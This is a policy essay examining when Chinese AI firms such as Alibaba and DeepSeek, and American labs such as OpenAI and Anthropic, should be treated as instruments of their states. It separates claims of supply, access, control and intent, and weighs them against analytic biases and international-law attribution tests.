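# When Private AI Companies Are Treated as Arms of the State in China and the United States

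## What it means to say a company acts for its state

In strategic analysis, attribution is the judgment that what a company does, or could do, should count as an act of its state. The question has become pressing in artificial intelligence because private companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, and both countries' armed forces want to use them. Officials and analysts in Washington often treat Chinese AI companies as instruments of the Chinese state, and those in Beijing can treat American AI companies as instruments of the Pentagon. A government that wrongly rejects this view of a company may let technology or data reach a rival's army, while one that wrongly accepts it punishes firms for decisions their state never made and may start arming against a plan that does not exist.

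Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing group, is an example of the American reading. On June 8, 2026, the US Department of Defense added it to the Section 1260H list, a public register of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. Stempel and Chiacu (2026) reported for Reuters that the Pentagon called Alibaba a contributor to China's defence industry under military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of joining civilian and defence research and production. The Pentagon based this on an affiliation with China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Alibaba sued two weeks later. In July, the judge suspended one effect of the listing, a restriction on lobbying, while the case went on (Fortune, 2026).

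OpenAI has been a Pentagon contractor since June 2025, when it announced a pilot programme worth up to $200 million (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026 it also agreed to deploy its models in classified settings.

An American analyst might write, "Alibaba belongs to the Chinese military's industrial base, so Beijing can use it as it likes." A Chinese analyst might write, "OpenAI builds AI for American warfighting, so its models show where Washington is heading." These sentences are invented, but published ones are similar. Fortune (2026) wrote on the day of the listing that the United States had declared Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to be aiding China's armed forces. Each invented sentence starts with a claim about the company that a reader could check. After "so", it makes a different kind of claim, about Beijing's control over Alibaba in the first sentence and about Washington's direction in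 the second.

### Four claims inside one sentence

At least four separate claims tend to travel together in sentences like these:

- A supply claim: the company sells to the military or works for it.
- An access claim: the state can obtain the company's data, discoveries or technology.
- A control claim: the state can direct what the company does, even against its wishes.
- An intent claim: the company's conduct shows what the state is trying to achieve.

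The supply claim is true of OpenAI, as both parties say, but the control claim does not follow from it. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company describes a contract under which it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack" (the filters and checks around the model), has its own security-cleared staff involved in the deployment, and can terminate if the government breaks the terms. It also names three uses it will not support: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions about people.

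The contract's limits depend on rules that the government writes. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the contract bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen the limits. A larger problem is that this is one party's account of a deal that both parties wanted, while a claim of control concerns what happens when the company does *not* want to go along. The contract is weak evidence in either direction, because outsiders cannot tell a willing supplier from an obedient one until the supplier and its government disagree.

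The evidence partly supports the access claim about OpenAI. OpenAI describes the classified deployment as cloud-only and says it does not hand over versions of its models without safeguards. By that description, the military can use the models without holding them. But the 2025 announcement offered government customers "insight into what's coming next", a modest form of access that gives officials early knowledge of the company's plans.

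The claim that Alibaba is affiliated with a ministry differs from a claim that a company sells to an army or takes orders from a government. WNYC's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and car maker BYD* quotes the Pentagon's more general reasoning from the previous year's update, which was that the Chinese military seeks technology and expertise from companies and universities that "appear to be civilian entities". This is an access claim, because it concerns what the army tries to acquire, and it could apply to a company that has never signed a defence contract.

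A White House memo, which the Financial Times described in November 2025 and Asia Times summarizes, contains more specific allegations. According to the memo, Alibaba gave China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), access to customer data such as IP addresses and payment records, and its employees passed on knowledge of unpatched software flaws. Alibaba also allegedly provided technical support for PLA operations against American targets, which would count as supply. The company rejected all the allegations.

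Alibaba's defence is easier to weigh when the supply, control and access claims are considered separately. Daily Sabah's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Alibaba says that an independent board governs the company, that no board member has a military affiliation, and that its products are for retail, logistics and business computing. The point about products answers a supply claim. The point about the board only partly answers a control claim, since a government can pressure a company whose board it did not appoint. Neither point answers an access claim, because a company built for retail is likely to hold millions of payment records.

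A military's access to a company's technology can be almost no evidence that the company acts for its state. Alibaba has released many of its Qwen language models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained models and run them without dealing with Alibaba. The PLA and the Pentagon therefore both have access to them.

Good evidence that a state controls a company is also evidence that it has access to the company's data, because a state that can order a company to do anything can order it to hand over its data. Access alone does not show control, since an army can obtain a firm's customer records without deciding what the firm will build next year.

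Intent is the hardest part to observe. The Pentagon and OpenAI described their 2025 contract differently. The Pentagon said OpenAI would address national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains", as quoted by The Washington Times. OpenAI wrote about administrative operations, including health care for service members and their families, acquisition data and cyber defence. A Chinese analyst trying to infer American aims from the contract would get a milder answer from OpenAI's description than from the Pentagon's. OpenAI also had its own reasons for the 2026 agreement. It says it wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and the AI labs, and that it asked for the same terms to be open to its competitors. An analyst may doubt that explanation, but treating the deal purely as a government move leaves out the company's motives.

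### Two different mistakes

When analysts slide from one claim to the next, two habits of thought often contribute. Critics of the resulting judgments tend to treat these habits as one, but they can lead to opposite conclusions.

Mirror imaging is the assumption that a rival thinks, or is organized, like one's own side. The standard account is in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer 1999), which grew out of articles Richards Heuer wrote for CIA analysts. In the chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer explains that analysts who do not know how the other side will act fill the gap by assuming it will act as the United States would. In 1977, for example, American intelligence had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many analysts, especially those who knew least about South Africa, tended to dismiss the evidence because, from an American perspective, Pretoria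 had no enemy against whom a bomb would be useful. Heuer concedes that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing better to go on, but warns against putting much confidence in the result.

The same habit can apply to institutions. An American who assumes that Alibaba could refuse an order from Beijing, sue, and stay in business, as a US firm might, is mirror imaging. So is a Chinese analyst who assumes that an American lab must do what the Pentagon asks because a Chinese firm in its place would have to. The American underestimates the Chinese government's power over companies, and the Chinese analyst overestimates the US government's.

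Centralization bias is the tendency to see a rival's scattered actions as one coordinated plan. The political scientist Robert Jervis described it in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). Heuer's chapter *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* quotes Jervis's remark that people are slow to notice accidents and coincidences and that instead "coordinated actions, plans and conspiracies are seen". Heuer attributes the bias to analysts' need to build a coherent story out of fragments, since a plan makes a more coherent story than a series of accidents and mistakes. Evidence of botched orders, bargaining between offices or coincidence also tends to surface only years later, in memoirs and archives, whereas the actions themselves are visible at once.

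In *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale counts 65 additions to the June 2026 list. Of these, 48 were subsidiaries of companies already listed, and only 17 were new parent-level entries. An American statute determines which companies are grouped on the list. Whatever reasons Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD had for their various dealings with the Chinese state, they could all be listed without carrying out a single plan.

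Asia Times notes that the Pentagon released an updated list in February 2026, withdrew it over concerns about diplomatic timing, and then published one in June. An observer in Beijing who expects centralized direction could also see a calculated threat, made and then held back, but officials who disagreed about timing would have produced the same sequence. Heuer warns that analysts who assume a single directing mind mistake inconsistency for cunning.

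An analyst can make either mistake without the other. An American analyst who believes, correctly, that Beijing could compel Alibaba to do a great deal is not mirror imaging. But if the analyst concludes from this, with no evidence of an order, that Beijing must have ordered Alibaba's latest product, that is centralization bias. A Chinese analyst might recognize that American labs compete and have no common plan, yet still assume that any of them would have to obey the Pentagon, which is mirror imaging.

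Mirror imaging and centralization bias also combine differently for American and Chinese analysts. Mirror imaging inclines an American to assume that Chinese companies are free, while centralization bias inclines the same person to assume that they are all following orders, so the errors may partly cancel. Both habits incline a Chinese analyst to overestimate how much the American state directs companies. This is an inference from the definitions and nobody seems to have measured it, but it gives some reason to expect that Chinese overestimates of the Pentagon's control over AI labs will be hard to correct.

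An attribution can still be correct if either bias influenced it. Governments do make plans that companies carry out, and Heuer himself observes that intelligence analysts see more hard evidence of real plots than most people do. Identifying a bias is a reason to look again for evidence that the state directed the company.

### The stricter question in international law

International lawyers apply a much stricter test than strategists usually do when deciding whether a private party's conduct counts as a state's. The main text is the *Draft articles on responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts*, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under the articles, private conduct does not generally count as the state's. Article 8 makes an exception when the state instructed the people involved to do what they did, or directed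 or controlled them while they did it.

Any one of the three (instructions, direction, control) is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct at issue. The Commission applies this even to state-owned companies. The law treats them as separate from their owner, so ownership alone does not make their acts the state's. The Commission cites a case in which a state-owned oil company had seized property. The tribunal did not attribute the seizure to the state because there was no proof that the government had used its ownership to direct it. A company's acts are attributed to the state if the company is exercising public powers, or if the state is using its ownership or control to bring about a particular result.

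The International Court of Justice applied a strict test for attributing a group's conduct to a state in its 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (the Nicaragua case). Nicaragua wanted the court to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contras, rebels fighting the Nicaraguan government. The court found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organized the main contra force, and accepted that at one stage the contras could not have carried out their most significant operations without American support. It still declined to attribute the abuses to the United States, because American participation, "even if preponderant or decisive", was insufficient in itself. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The United States remained responsible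 for its own conduct, including its support for the contras.

The court also distinguished control that a state could exercise from control it had exercised. The judges recognized that the contras' dependence on American aid gave Washington potential control over them, since it could threaten to stop the aid, but found too little evidence of how far Washington had used that control.

In the Tadić case of 1999, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a less strict test, requiring only "overall control" of an armed group. The state still had to take part in planning and supervising military operations, not just provide money and equipment. The Commission notes that the tribunal was trying individuals and deciding whether a conflict counted as international, not whether a state was responsible for the group's acts.

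A Pentagon contract, whatever its size, does not make OpenAI's decisions acts of the United States under Article 8. If a PLA officer instructed Alibaba employees to hand over details of a software flaw, doing so could count as an act of China, but Alibaba's pricing of cloud storage that same week would not.

A defence planner has good reason to ask an easier question than a court does. Courts decide who is responsible for a past act, whereas a planner has to guess what a government could make a company do in a war, so leverage the government has not used still matters a great deal. If an American planner concludes that Beijing could commandeer Alibaba's data centres, that is worth preparing for, but it does not show that Beijing chose what Alibaba built last year.

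## The American case that Chinese AI firms serve the party-state

Many American officials believe that no Chinese company can be independent of the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it runs. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, applied this view to Alibaba in a November 2025 statement, *Alibaba Shouldn't Have Access to U.S. Markets and Innovation*. He said Alibaba "has no choice but to give up sensitive data on its customers" and to report software vulnerabilities to the party. If it refused, he said, it would face serious consequences, "just like Jack Ma did". Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, largely withdrew from public life after criticizing Chinese regulators in 2020.

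Moolenaar makes a strong claim about control. If he is right, it hardly matters whether Alibaba wants to help the army or whether anyone finds a written order.

### A policy older than the companies

The case usually begins with military-civil fusion. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study, traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping introduced "civil-military integration". Deng wanted state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, which would help the economy and make them more efficient. Hu Jintao introduced the term "military-civil fusion" in 2007. Under Xi Jinping, the emphasis shifted towards bringing civilian technology into the army and letting civilian firms compete for defence contracts.

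Xi seems to have made military-civil fusion a national strategy in 2015, according to Martinson's article in The Diplomat, *The Staged Death of China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2026). The 2016 five-year plan gave the strategy its own subsection, with the sea, space and cyberspace as priorities. In 2017 the party set up a central commission to run it, with Xi as director, and the provinces set up their own commissions.

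China's military-civil fusion strategy covers far more than weapons. In *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), a brief for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai describe it as ranging from big data and infrastructure to logistics and wartime mobilization. The Trump administration's May 2020 order restricting visas for some Chinese students and researchers defined fusion much more narrowly, as actions "to acquire and divert foreign technologies". Kania and Laskai object that this describes technology transfer in general and has little to do with the core of the Chinese policy. Under the order's definition, any company that takes part in fusion is also helping to take foreign technology, so nobody has to produce separate evidence for the access claim.

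### Why the term disappeared

Chinese leaders have since stopped using the term in most public documents. According to Martinson, Xi last used it in public in 2019, also the last year it appeared in the government's annual work report. Beijing left it out of both the 2021 five-year plan and the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026.

Martinson thinks Beijing has abandoned the name "military-civil fusion" (MCF) but not the policy, though on another reading it has abandoned the policy too, perhaps to ease relations with Washington. The party's charter still listed the strategy after its 2022 revision, and the commission in Shandong province was still operating in 2025. An appendix to Guangdong's 2021 plan mentioned a forthcoming five-year plan for fusion, which the province never published. In Qingdao, a "Joint Laboratory for Maritime MCF", led by a rear admiral, dropped the phrase from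 its name but continued its research on undersea warfare.

The 2026 plan also points to continuity. Chapter 56, in WKO's English translation, *15th Five Year Plan*, covers "Integrated National Strategies and Strategic Capabilities". Xi used almost the same words in his 2017 speech to the party congress, so the replacement term is as old as the commission. In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, Tang reads the chapter as continuing fusion and adding "green channels" to speed cutting-edge civilian technology into military use. McFaul and colleagues say it is unclear why use of the older term declined, but they judge that Beijing's goals have stayed the same.

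The second reading is much better supported. A government that had given up on fusion would have little reason to keep the commissions open and add faster routes for civilian suppliers. But the evidence concerns the state's aims and its own offices. Martinson's detailed examples are provincial governments and research institutes, not private AI companies. He fairly warns that a lack of evidence doesn't prove that something is absent, but a missing phrase doesn't prove that private companies participate either.

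### The levers

China's best-known means of getting companies to serve its policies is the *National Intelligence Law* (2017). Article 7 obliges every organization and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with the state intelligence work", as the law provides, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Under Article 14, as Du and Yu (2020) summarize it, an intelligence department may require any relevant organization or citizen to give "necessary support, assistance or cooperation".

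Together, the two articles strongly support the claim that the state can get access to company data, because they give an agency a legal basis for demanding a company's customer records. The secrecy duty also makes denials less informative, because a company that had complied could not lawfully admit it. Such a denial is not evidence of guilt, since an innocent company would issue the same one. The articles give weaker support to the claim that the state controls these companies. They concern intelligence work and don't let an agency decide which models a company trains or what it charges for them. The law may also have changed practice less than its fame suggests. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* describes it as codifying existing practice while adding some significant new principles.

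The intelligence law mentions intelligence agencies, but the older National Security Law of 2015 also covers the military. According to China Justice Observer's summary, it requires citizens and organizations to give "necessary support and assistance" to state security bodies, the police and "relevant military organs". This again supports an access claim, and the wording is loose enough to cover some services too.

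China's defence laws come closer to giving the state control over companies. Article 9 of the 1997 National Defense Law, which Kania and Laskai quote, provided for legal action against anyone who "refuses to perform national defense obligations". The National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian resources, which could include an AI company's data centres, once it has formally decided to mobilize. An American planner thinking about a war over Taiwan has good reason to take this seriously. But the requisition power is for emergencies, and it does not help explain what Alibaba or DeepSeek does in an ordinary year.

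The party's charter calls for a party organization in any enterprise with at least three party members, so nearly every large Chinese company has a party committee. The committee gives officials a channel to management, which supports a limited claim of control. But a company that mostly ignores Beijing would have a committee too, so having one is weak evidence that a company takes orders. Kania and Laskai cite corporate governance studies that found even state-owned companies did not always follow party orders and often complied only symbolically. In private companies, the political connections of the board or the chief executive seem to matter most.

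In an arrangement often called a golden share, the state buys around 1 percent of a company or a subsidiary and receives powers out of proportion to its stake, such as a board seat or a veto. In 2021, for example, a state-backed investor took 1 percent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and a seat on its board. A golden share supports the claim that the state controls a company more directly than a party committee does, because it carries rights over actual decisions. The extent of that control depends on which decisions the rights cover, so a veto over published content would not let an official direct a company's military sales.

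Ordinary state investment is more common among AI start-ups and harder to interpret. The data company WireScreen (2026) traced the ownership of five start-ups and found a different mix of money from founders, large technology platforms and the state in each. WireScreen concludes that "Private or state-owned?" is the wrong question. A minority stake gives the state influence and probably information, but usually not the power to overrule the other owners.

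State funds can also pull companies towards defence work. Kania and Laskai counted more than 35 funds set up since 2015 to invest in military-civil fusion, with expected funding of over $68.5 billion. That total should be discounted somewhat, because officials often announce what they hope to raise, some funds do not spend what they have, and some of the money may return to the old state arms makers. A fund can help to create a military supplier, so it lends some support to the claim that the companies it backs supply the military. It is also good evidence of the state's intent, which does not have to be inferred from a company's behaviour. But a company that takes a subsidy has responded to an incentive, and might have turned down the same work without the money.

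Taken one at a time, most of these levers look weaker than Moolenaar's phrase "no choice" suggests. His side can reasonably reply that they all affect the same few people. A founder who receives a request from an intelligence agency may also have a party committee in the building, a state fund among the shareholders and licences that officials can decline to renew, and will remember what happened to Jack Ma. No single lever has to be decisive, and the founder may comply before anyone uses one. This makes the claim of state control more plausible but also harder to test, because a company that complies in advance leaves no record of an order.

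### What officials allege about Alibaba and DeepSeek

The White House memo about Alibaba makes the most serious public allegation against a Chinese AI company. It includes declassified "top secret" intelligence, according to Asia Times. The memo alleges that Alibaba employees gave the PLA advanced AI services, as well as customer data and information about software flaws. AFP's *Alibaba denies report it helps China's military target US* (2025) notes that the Financial Times could not independently verify the claims. Bloomberg Law's *White House Memo Claims Alibaba Has China Military Ties, FT Says* (2025) reports that the memo did not specify what the Chinese military was targeting in the United States.

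Alibaba told AFP that the assertions were "completely false" and called the memo a "malicious PR operation" by a "rogue voice" who wanted to undermine President Trump's recent trade deal with China. It is doubtful that only a rogue voice held this suspicion. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Cited Alibaba on China Military Aid in Oct. 7 Memo* (2025) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg told Congress in a letter, weeks before the trade deal, that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD belonged on the list of companies that aid the Chinese military. Still, two parts of a government can share a mistaken view, and Feinberg's letter does not confirm the details in the memo.

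China's embassy in Washington gave a narrower denial. Its spokesman wrote on X that Beijing will never make companies gather or hand over data "located in foreign countries in violation of local laws". The denial doesn't cover data stored in China or anything a company hands over voluntarily.

If the memo is accurate, it shows that Alibaba provided access and some supply, but not that Beijing forced it to. Moolenaar added the claim of compulsion in a statement responding to the Financial Times story.

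American officials have described DeepSeek, the start-up whose cheap and capable models startled Silicon Valley in January 2025, in almost the opposite terms. A senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so. NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls* carried the interview, in which the official also said that:

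- DeepSeek had provided technology services to PLA research institutions.
- Procurement records of the PLA and related bodies referred to the company more than 150 times.
- The company shared user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus.

Reuters could not verify the procurement records. The number of references is also hard to interpret because DeepSeek gives its models away, so a PLA institute could request a system built on one without dealing with the company. The official, however, said that the support went "above and beyond open-source access". If so, the services to research institutions are the important allegation, and the 150 references add little to it.

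The word "willingly" fits poorly with the American argument that Beijing can force companies to help. If DeepSeek helped the army by choice, it is a military supplier, which may be reason enough to restrict it, but its conduct is not evidence of that power. In an earlier report on DeepSeek, quoted by CyberScoop, Moolenaar's committee alleged that the company's website and app act as a "direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering", then raised the possibility that DeepSeek "can function" as an intelligence asset.

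### The House chairs' report on open-weight models

On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino (2026), the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, published a joint report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. They had asked for documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and had received classified briefings. They write in the foreword that the developers of such models increasingly "answer to Beijing". They had partly formed this judgment before the investigation. The April announcement of the investigation, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), already contained the phrase "Chinese Communist AI models".

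The access claim is weak in the cases the chairs studied. Airbnb told them that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and both Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that the committees accept that hosting the models on American servers makes it much less likely that user data will go directly to China. The chairs worry more that the models may reflect their developers' priorities and assumptions, and that American companies may come to depend on them.

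The chairs' main claim is that China intends to make other countries dependent on its AI models. One of the report's findings is that open-weight release is a "deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence", and the House Select Committee on China (2026) announced the report under the headline "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models". The chairs have real evidence for this. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy have written about combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Developers are also selling at a loss with help from state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing power.

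This shows that Beijing wants the world to use Chinese models and helps pay for that, but not that Alibaba or DeepSeek released a particular model for Beijing's reasons. A company with little reputation abroad can gain users and outside developers by giving its models away, and might do so without any state plan.

The chairs also report signs that access to Chinese models is tightening. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. The chairs treat this as the next phase of the plan, in which the supplier starts charging customers who can no longer leave. They may be right, but the same sequence would occur if officials had changed their minds or companies had started to run short of money. If both giving models away and withholding them count as signs of the strategy,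 neither is strong evidence for it.

Another version of the American case does not require the party to have a plan. In a June 2026 study of seven Chinese developers, CNAS (2026) argues that wide use of their systems gives the party leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger", and that dependence is therefore a risk whatever the developers intended. This is a better argument than the chairs' claim about strategy, because evidence that a company made its own decisions does not refute it. But it still relies on the party's levers over companies, since dependence on Alibaba gives the party leverage only if the party can make Alibaba exploit it.

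### Kania and Laskai's objection

Kania and Laskai wrote their brief after senior American officials began describing military-civil fusion as a legal duty. Vice President Mike Pence said in 2019 that companies in China "must share their technologies with the Chinese military". Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said much the same in January 2020, adding "under penalty of law".

Kania and Laskai found no such law. The investor Peter Thiel had cited a constitutional amendment, but it seems to have been a change to the party's charter, which binds only party members and lists fusion as one of several strategies. China's legislature had a draft law on fusion by 2018 but had made little progress with it by 2020. Chinese experts complained that the lack of a clear legal basis was holding the policy back.

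They argue more broadly that Americans mistake the ambition of the policy for its results. Chinese leaders keep calling for fusion, they say, because state-owned arms makers still dominate defence work and private companies still struggle to get in. Chinese experts estimated that only 2 percent of private high-tech companies did any defence work in 2019, compared with less than 1 percent in 2010. Companies with foreign investors could not get the necessary licences, which ruled out many leading technology firms unless officials made exceptions. Some companies also stalled when regulators asked for data.

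Kania and Laskai acknowledge that the big technology companies had some military ties. They mention a joint laboratory between Baidu and a state defence electronics group that reportedly worked on AI for command and control, and they say Alibaba's cloud business had apparently supported data centres meant to promote fusion.

One reply to them is that the brief is nearly six years old. McFaul and colleagues have since found that private-looking companies win a substantial share of the PLA's published AI contracts, but cannot tell whether fusion policy is the reason. Kania herself told a congressional commission, in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion* (2023), that the policy "must be recognized as a consequential component" of Beijing's strategy to surpass the United States. That is compatible with the brief, which also took the policy seriously. Tang's analysis of the 2026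 plan partly supports each side. Tang takes the repetition of old goals as a sign that past reforms fell short, but also sees new regulations that could make the next five years more productive.

Pence and Pompeo were wrong about the law, but Kania and Laskai agree that the party-state does not need a law to force a company to hand over technology that the government or the army wants. They doubt that this happens routinely and argue that force cannot build a system of cooperation among the thousands of suppliers behind a modern weapon.

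That argument applies better to fighter jets than to software. An official who obtains a trained model or a list of unpatched flaws has something the army can use at once, without the willing help of many suppliers. Low participation in defence work is therefore less reassuring for AI than for most military technology. It is still somewhat reassuring, because models go out of date within months and attackers can no longer use a flaw once someone patches it. An army that relied on coercion would have to keep going back to the same companies, and would still need engineers to make what it took work in the field.

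## The Chinese case that American AI labs serve the Pentagon

Chinese analysts can cite the Pentagon's own announcements to argue that American AI labs work for the military. On June 16, 2025, the Pentagon announced an award to OpenAI for prototype AI systems. On July 14, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) presented OpenAI's award together with new ones to Anthropic, Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Each award was worth up to $200 million. According to the CDAO (2025), the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which AI systems carry out chains of tasks with little supervision. The office's chief said the military would use commercial AI in warfighting and intelligence as well as office work.

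### What the Pentagon bought

The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the government may pay under an agreement. An obligation is the amount it has legally committed so far. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists an obligation to OpenAI of $1,999,998 at signing, or 1 percent of the ceiling. *HQ08832590012*, a page on the contract-tracking site HigherGov, still showed about $2 million obligated at the end of March 2026. By then the end date had been extended by a year, to June 2027, and the award's potential value had risen by one dollar. HigherGov shows that Google's agreement also started with $1,999,998 obligated.

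Readers in Beijing might understandably miss this. *OpenAI's $200 Million Pentagon Deal Signals Deepening Silicon Valley Pivot* (zhangxinyue, 2025), in the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, reported that OpenAI had secured a one-year, $200 million contract. The state newspaper China Daily ran a Reuters story, *OpenAI wins $200 million US defense contract* (2025), so Western reporting contributed to the mistake.

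The tracker's figures cover individual agreements, not everything the military pays a company. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a separate $3.5 million contract under which OpenAI provided "AI platform training" to the Pentagon's cyberwarfare command. That is more than the government had committed under the much better known prototype agreement.

Threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract would not, by itself, give the Pentagon much control over the company. Poulson cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's projected yearly revenue had reached $19 billion by March 2026. Even if the Pentagon paid the contract's full $200 million in one year, that would be about 1 percent of the total, so Anthropic does not depend on the Pentagon's money as the contras depended on American aid.

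The terms of the agreements support the Chinese reading better than the money does. The Intercept, an American investigative news site, sued for the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes an "information sharing" provision in all four agreements that lets the Pentagon give the companies test data, its plans for adopting AI, and briefings on military missions and threats. One stated purpose of the briefings is "to inform development / release of technologies".

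The companies, in turn, comment on the Pentagon's AI strategies, brief officials on the performance of the companies' models, and forecast where the technology is going and what risks it may bring. Their engineers and policy staff join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how America's adversaries use AI. In February 2026, when OpenAI agreed to put its models on classified networks, an amendment provided for company engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run American operations around the world.

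These terms leave little doubt about the supply claim, and they greatly strengthen the access claim, since officials get regular briefings on the companies' current models and on what may come next. They also give the control claim some support, because companies that let military briefings inform what they develop and release are giving a customer a role in their planning. But informing a company's decisions is much weaker than instructing it, and large customers in other industries often influence what their suppliers make.

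The companies also influence the Pentagon. The Intercept interviewed two critics with opposite worries. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, said that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon to build systems for surveillance and killing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, objected that AI labs were taking over judgments about risk that belong to democratic government. Khlaaf's objection complicates the Chinese case, because if the labs help write the Pentagon's AI strategy and tell it which dangers to expect, it isn't obvious that the Pentagon is in charge.

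One released document seems to go further. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), it describes special OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would seldom turn down a request. OpenAI says that this was a Pentagon draft, that it rejected the wording, and that the Pentagon removed it. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing on the document marks it as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed it was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and eventually said it was not the final text. The government has blacked out everything under the same heading in the version signed on February 27.

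Either way, the Pentagon wanted a more obedient model. If OpenAI's account is right, the company objected and got its way, which is evidence against government control. If the account is wrong, the company accepted a condition it had not hinted at in public. No one in Beijing or Washington can tell which is true without seeing the signed contract.

### Officers, directors and talk of rivalry

Three days before the OpenAI award, the US Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) names them as Shyam Sankar of the defence software company Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, OpenAI's chief product officer Kevin Weil, and Bob McGrew, who had previously led research at OpenAI. They serve part-time as senior advisers in a unit called Detachment 201 and keep their civilian jobs. No public evidence connects Weil's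 commission with the award, but people tend to read coincidences like this as planned.

If the PLA made a serving Alibaba executive a lieutenant colonel, the Pentagon would very probably cite it as a reason for keeping the company on the Section 1260H list. Still, a reserve commission gives the Army a claim on Weil's time in uniform but no control over what OpenAI sells. The first four officers have brought industry advice to the Army, which credits them with influencing its analysis of munitions supply chains, its industrial investments and its early strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology.

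The connection with the labs has also weakened. By the time the U.S. Army published *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), Weil was no longer OpenAI's chief product officer. Of the three new officers, one came from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, one came from a venture capital firm, and one had made a career at Facebook and Reddit.

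OpenAI has a more lasting tie in Paul Nakasone, a board member who previously ran both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command, the customer for the $3.5 million training contract. OpenAI would find it harder than Alibaba does to say that its board has no military ties. Poulson asked what OpenAI had done about a possible conflict of interest before it won the contract and got no answer. A conflict of interest is a fair worry, but it differs from state control because Nakasone no longer answers to the government, unlike an official who holds a board seat through a golden share.

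A Chinese analyst might also cite the labs' own language. Announcing its award, Anthropic wrote that democracies must keep "technological leadership to protect against authoritarian misuse". It did not name China, but most Chinese readers would assume it meant their country. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*, xAI promised to "accelerate America" and talked mostly about government services and science. The bluntest phrase in these announcements, "strategic advantage over our adversaries", came from the head of the CDAO.

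Anthropic's sentence shows that the company shares one of Washington's aims, or wants its customer to think so. It is poor evidence of government control, because a company might write it under orders, out of sincere belief, or to make the sale.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

Direct comment by Chinese ministries on the July 2025 awards is hard to find. The most relevant official statements date from March 2026 and were responses to questions about other events, so they can't be treated as reactions to the contracts.

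China's foreign ministry came closest to treating American companies as arms of the state. A Shenzhen TV reporter asked about reports that the Pentagon was discussing a project with AI companies to automatically search China's power grids and other networks for weaknesses. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that the US government "even asks major tech companies to directly serve" its geopolitical, political and military targets (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). Mao was accusing Washington, and she left open whether the companies agree to such requests or could refuse them.

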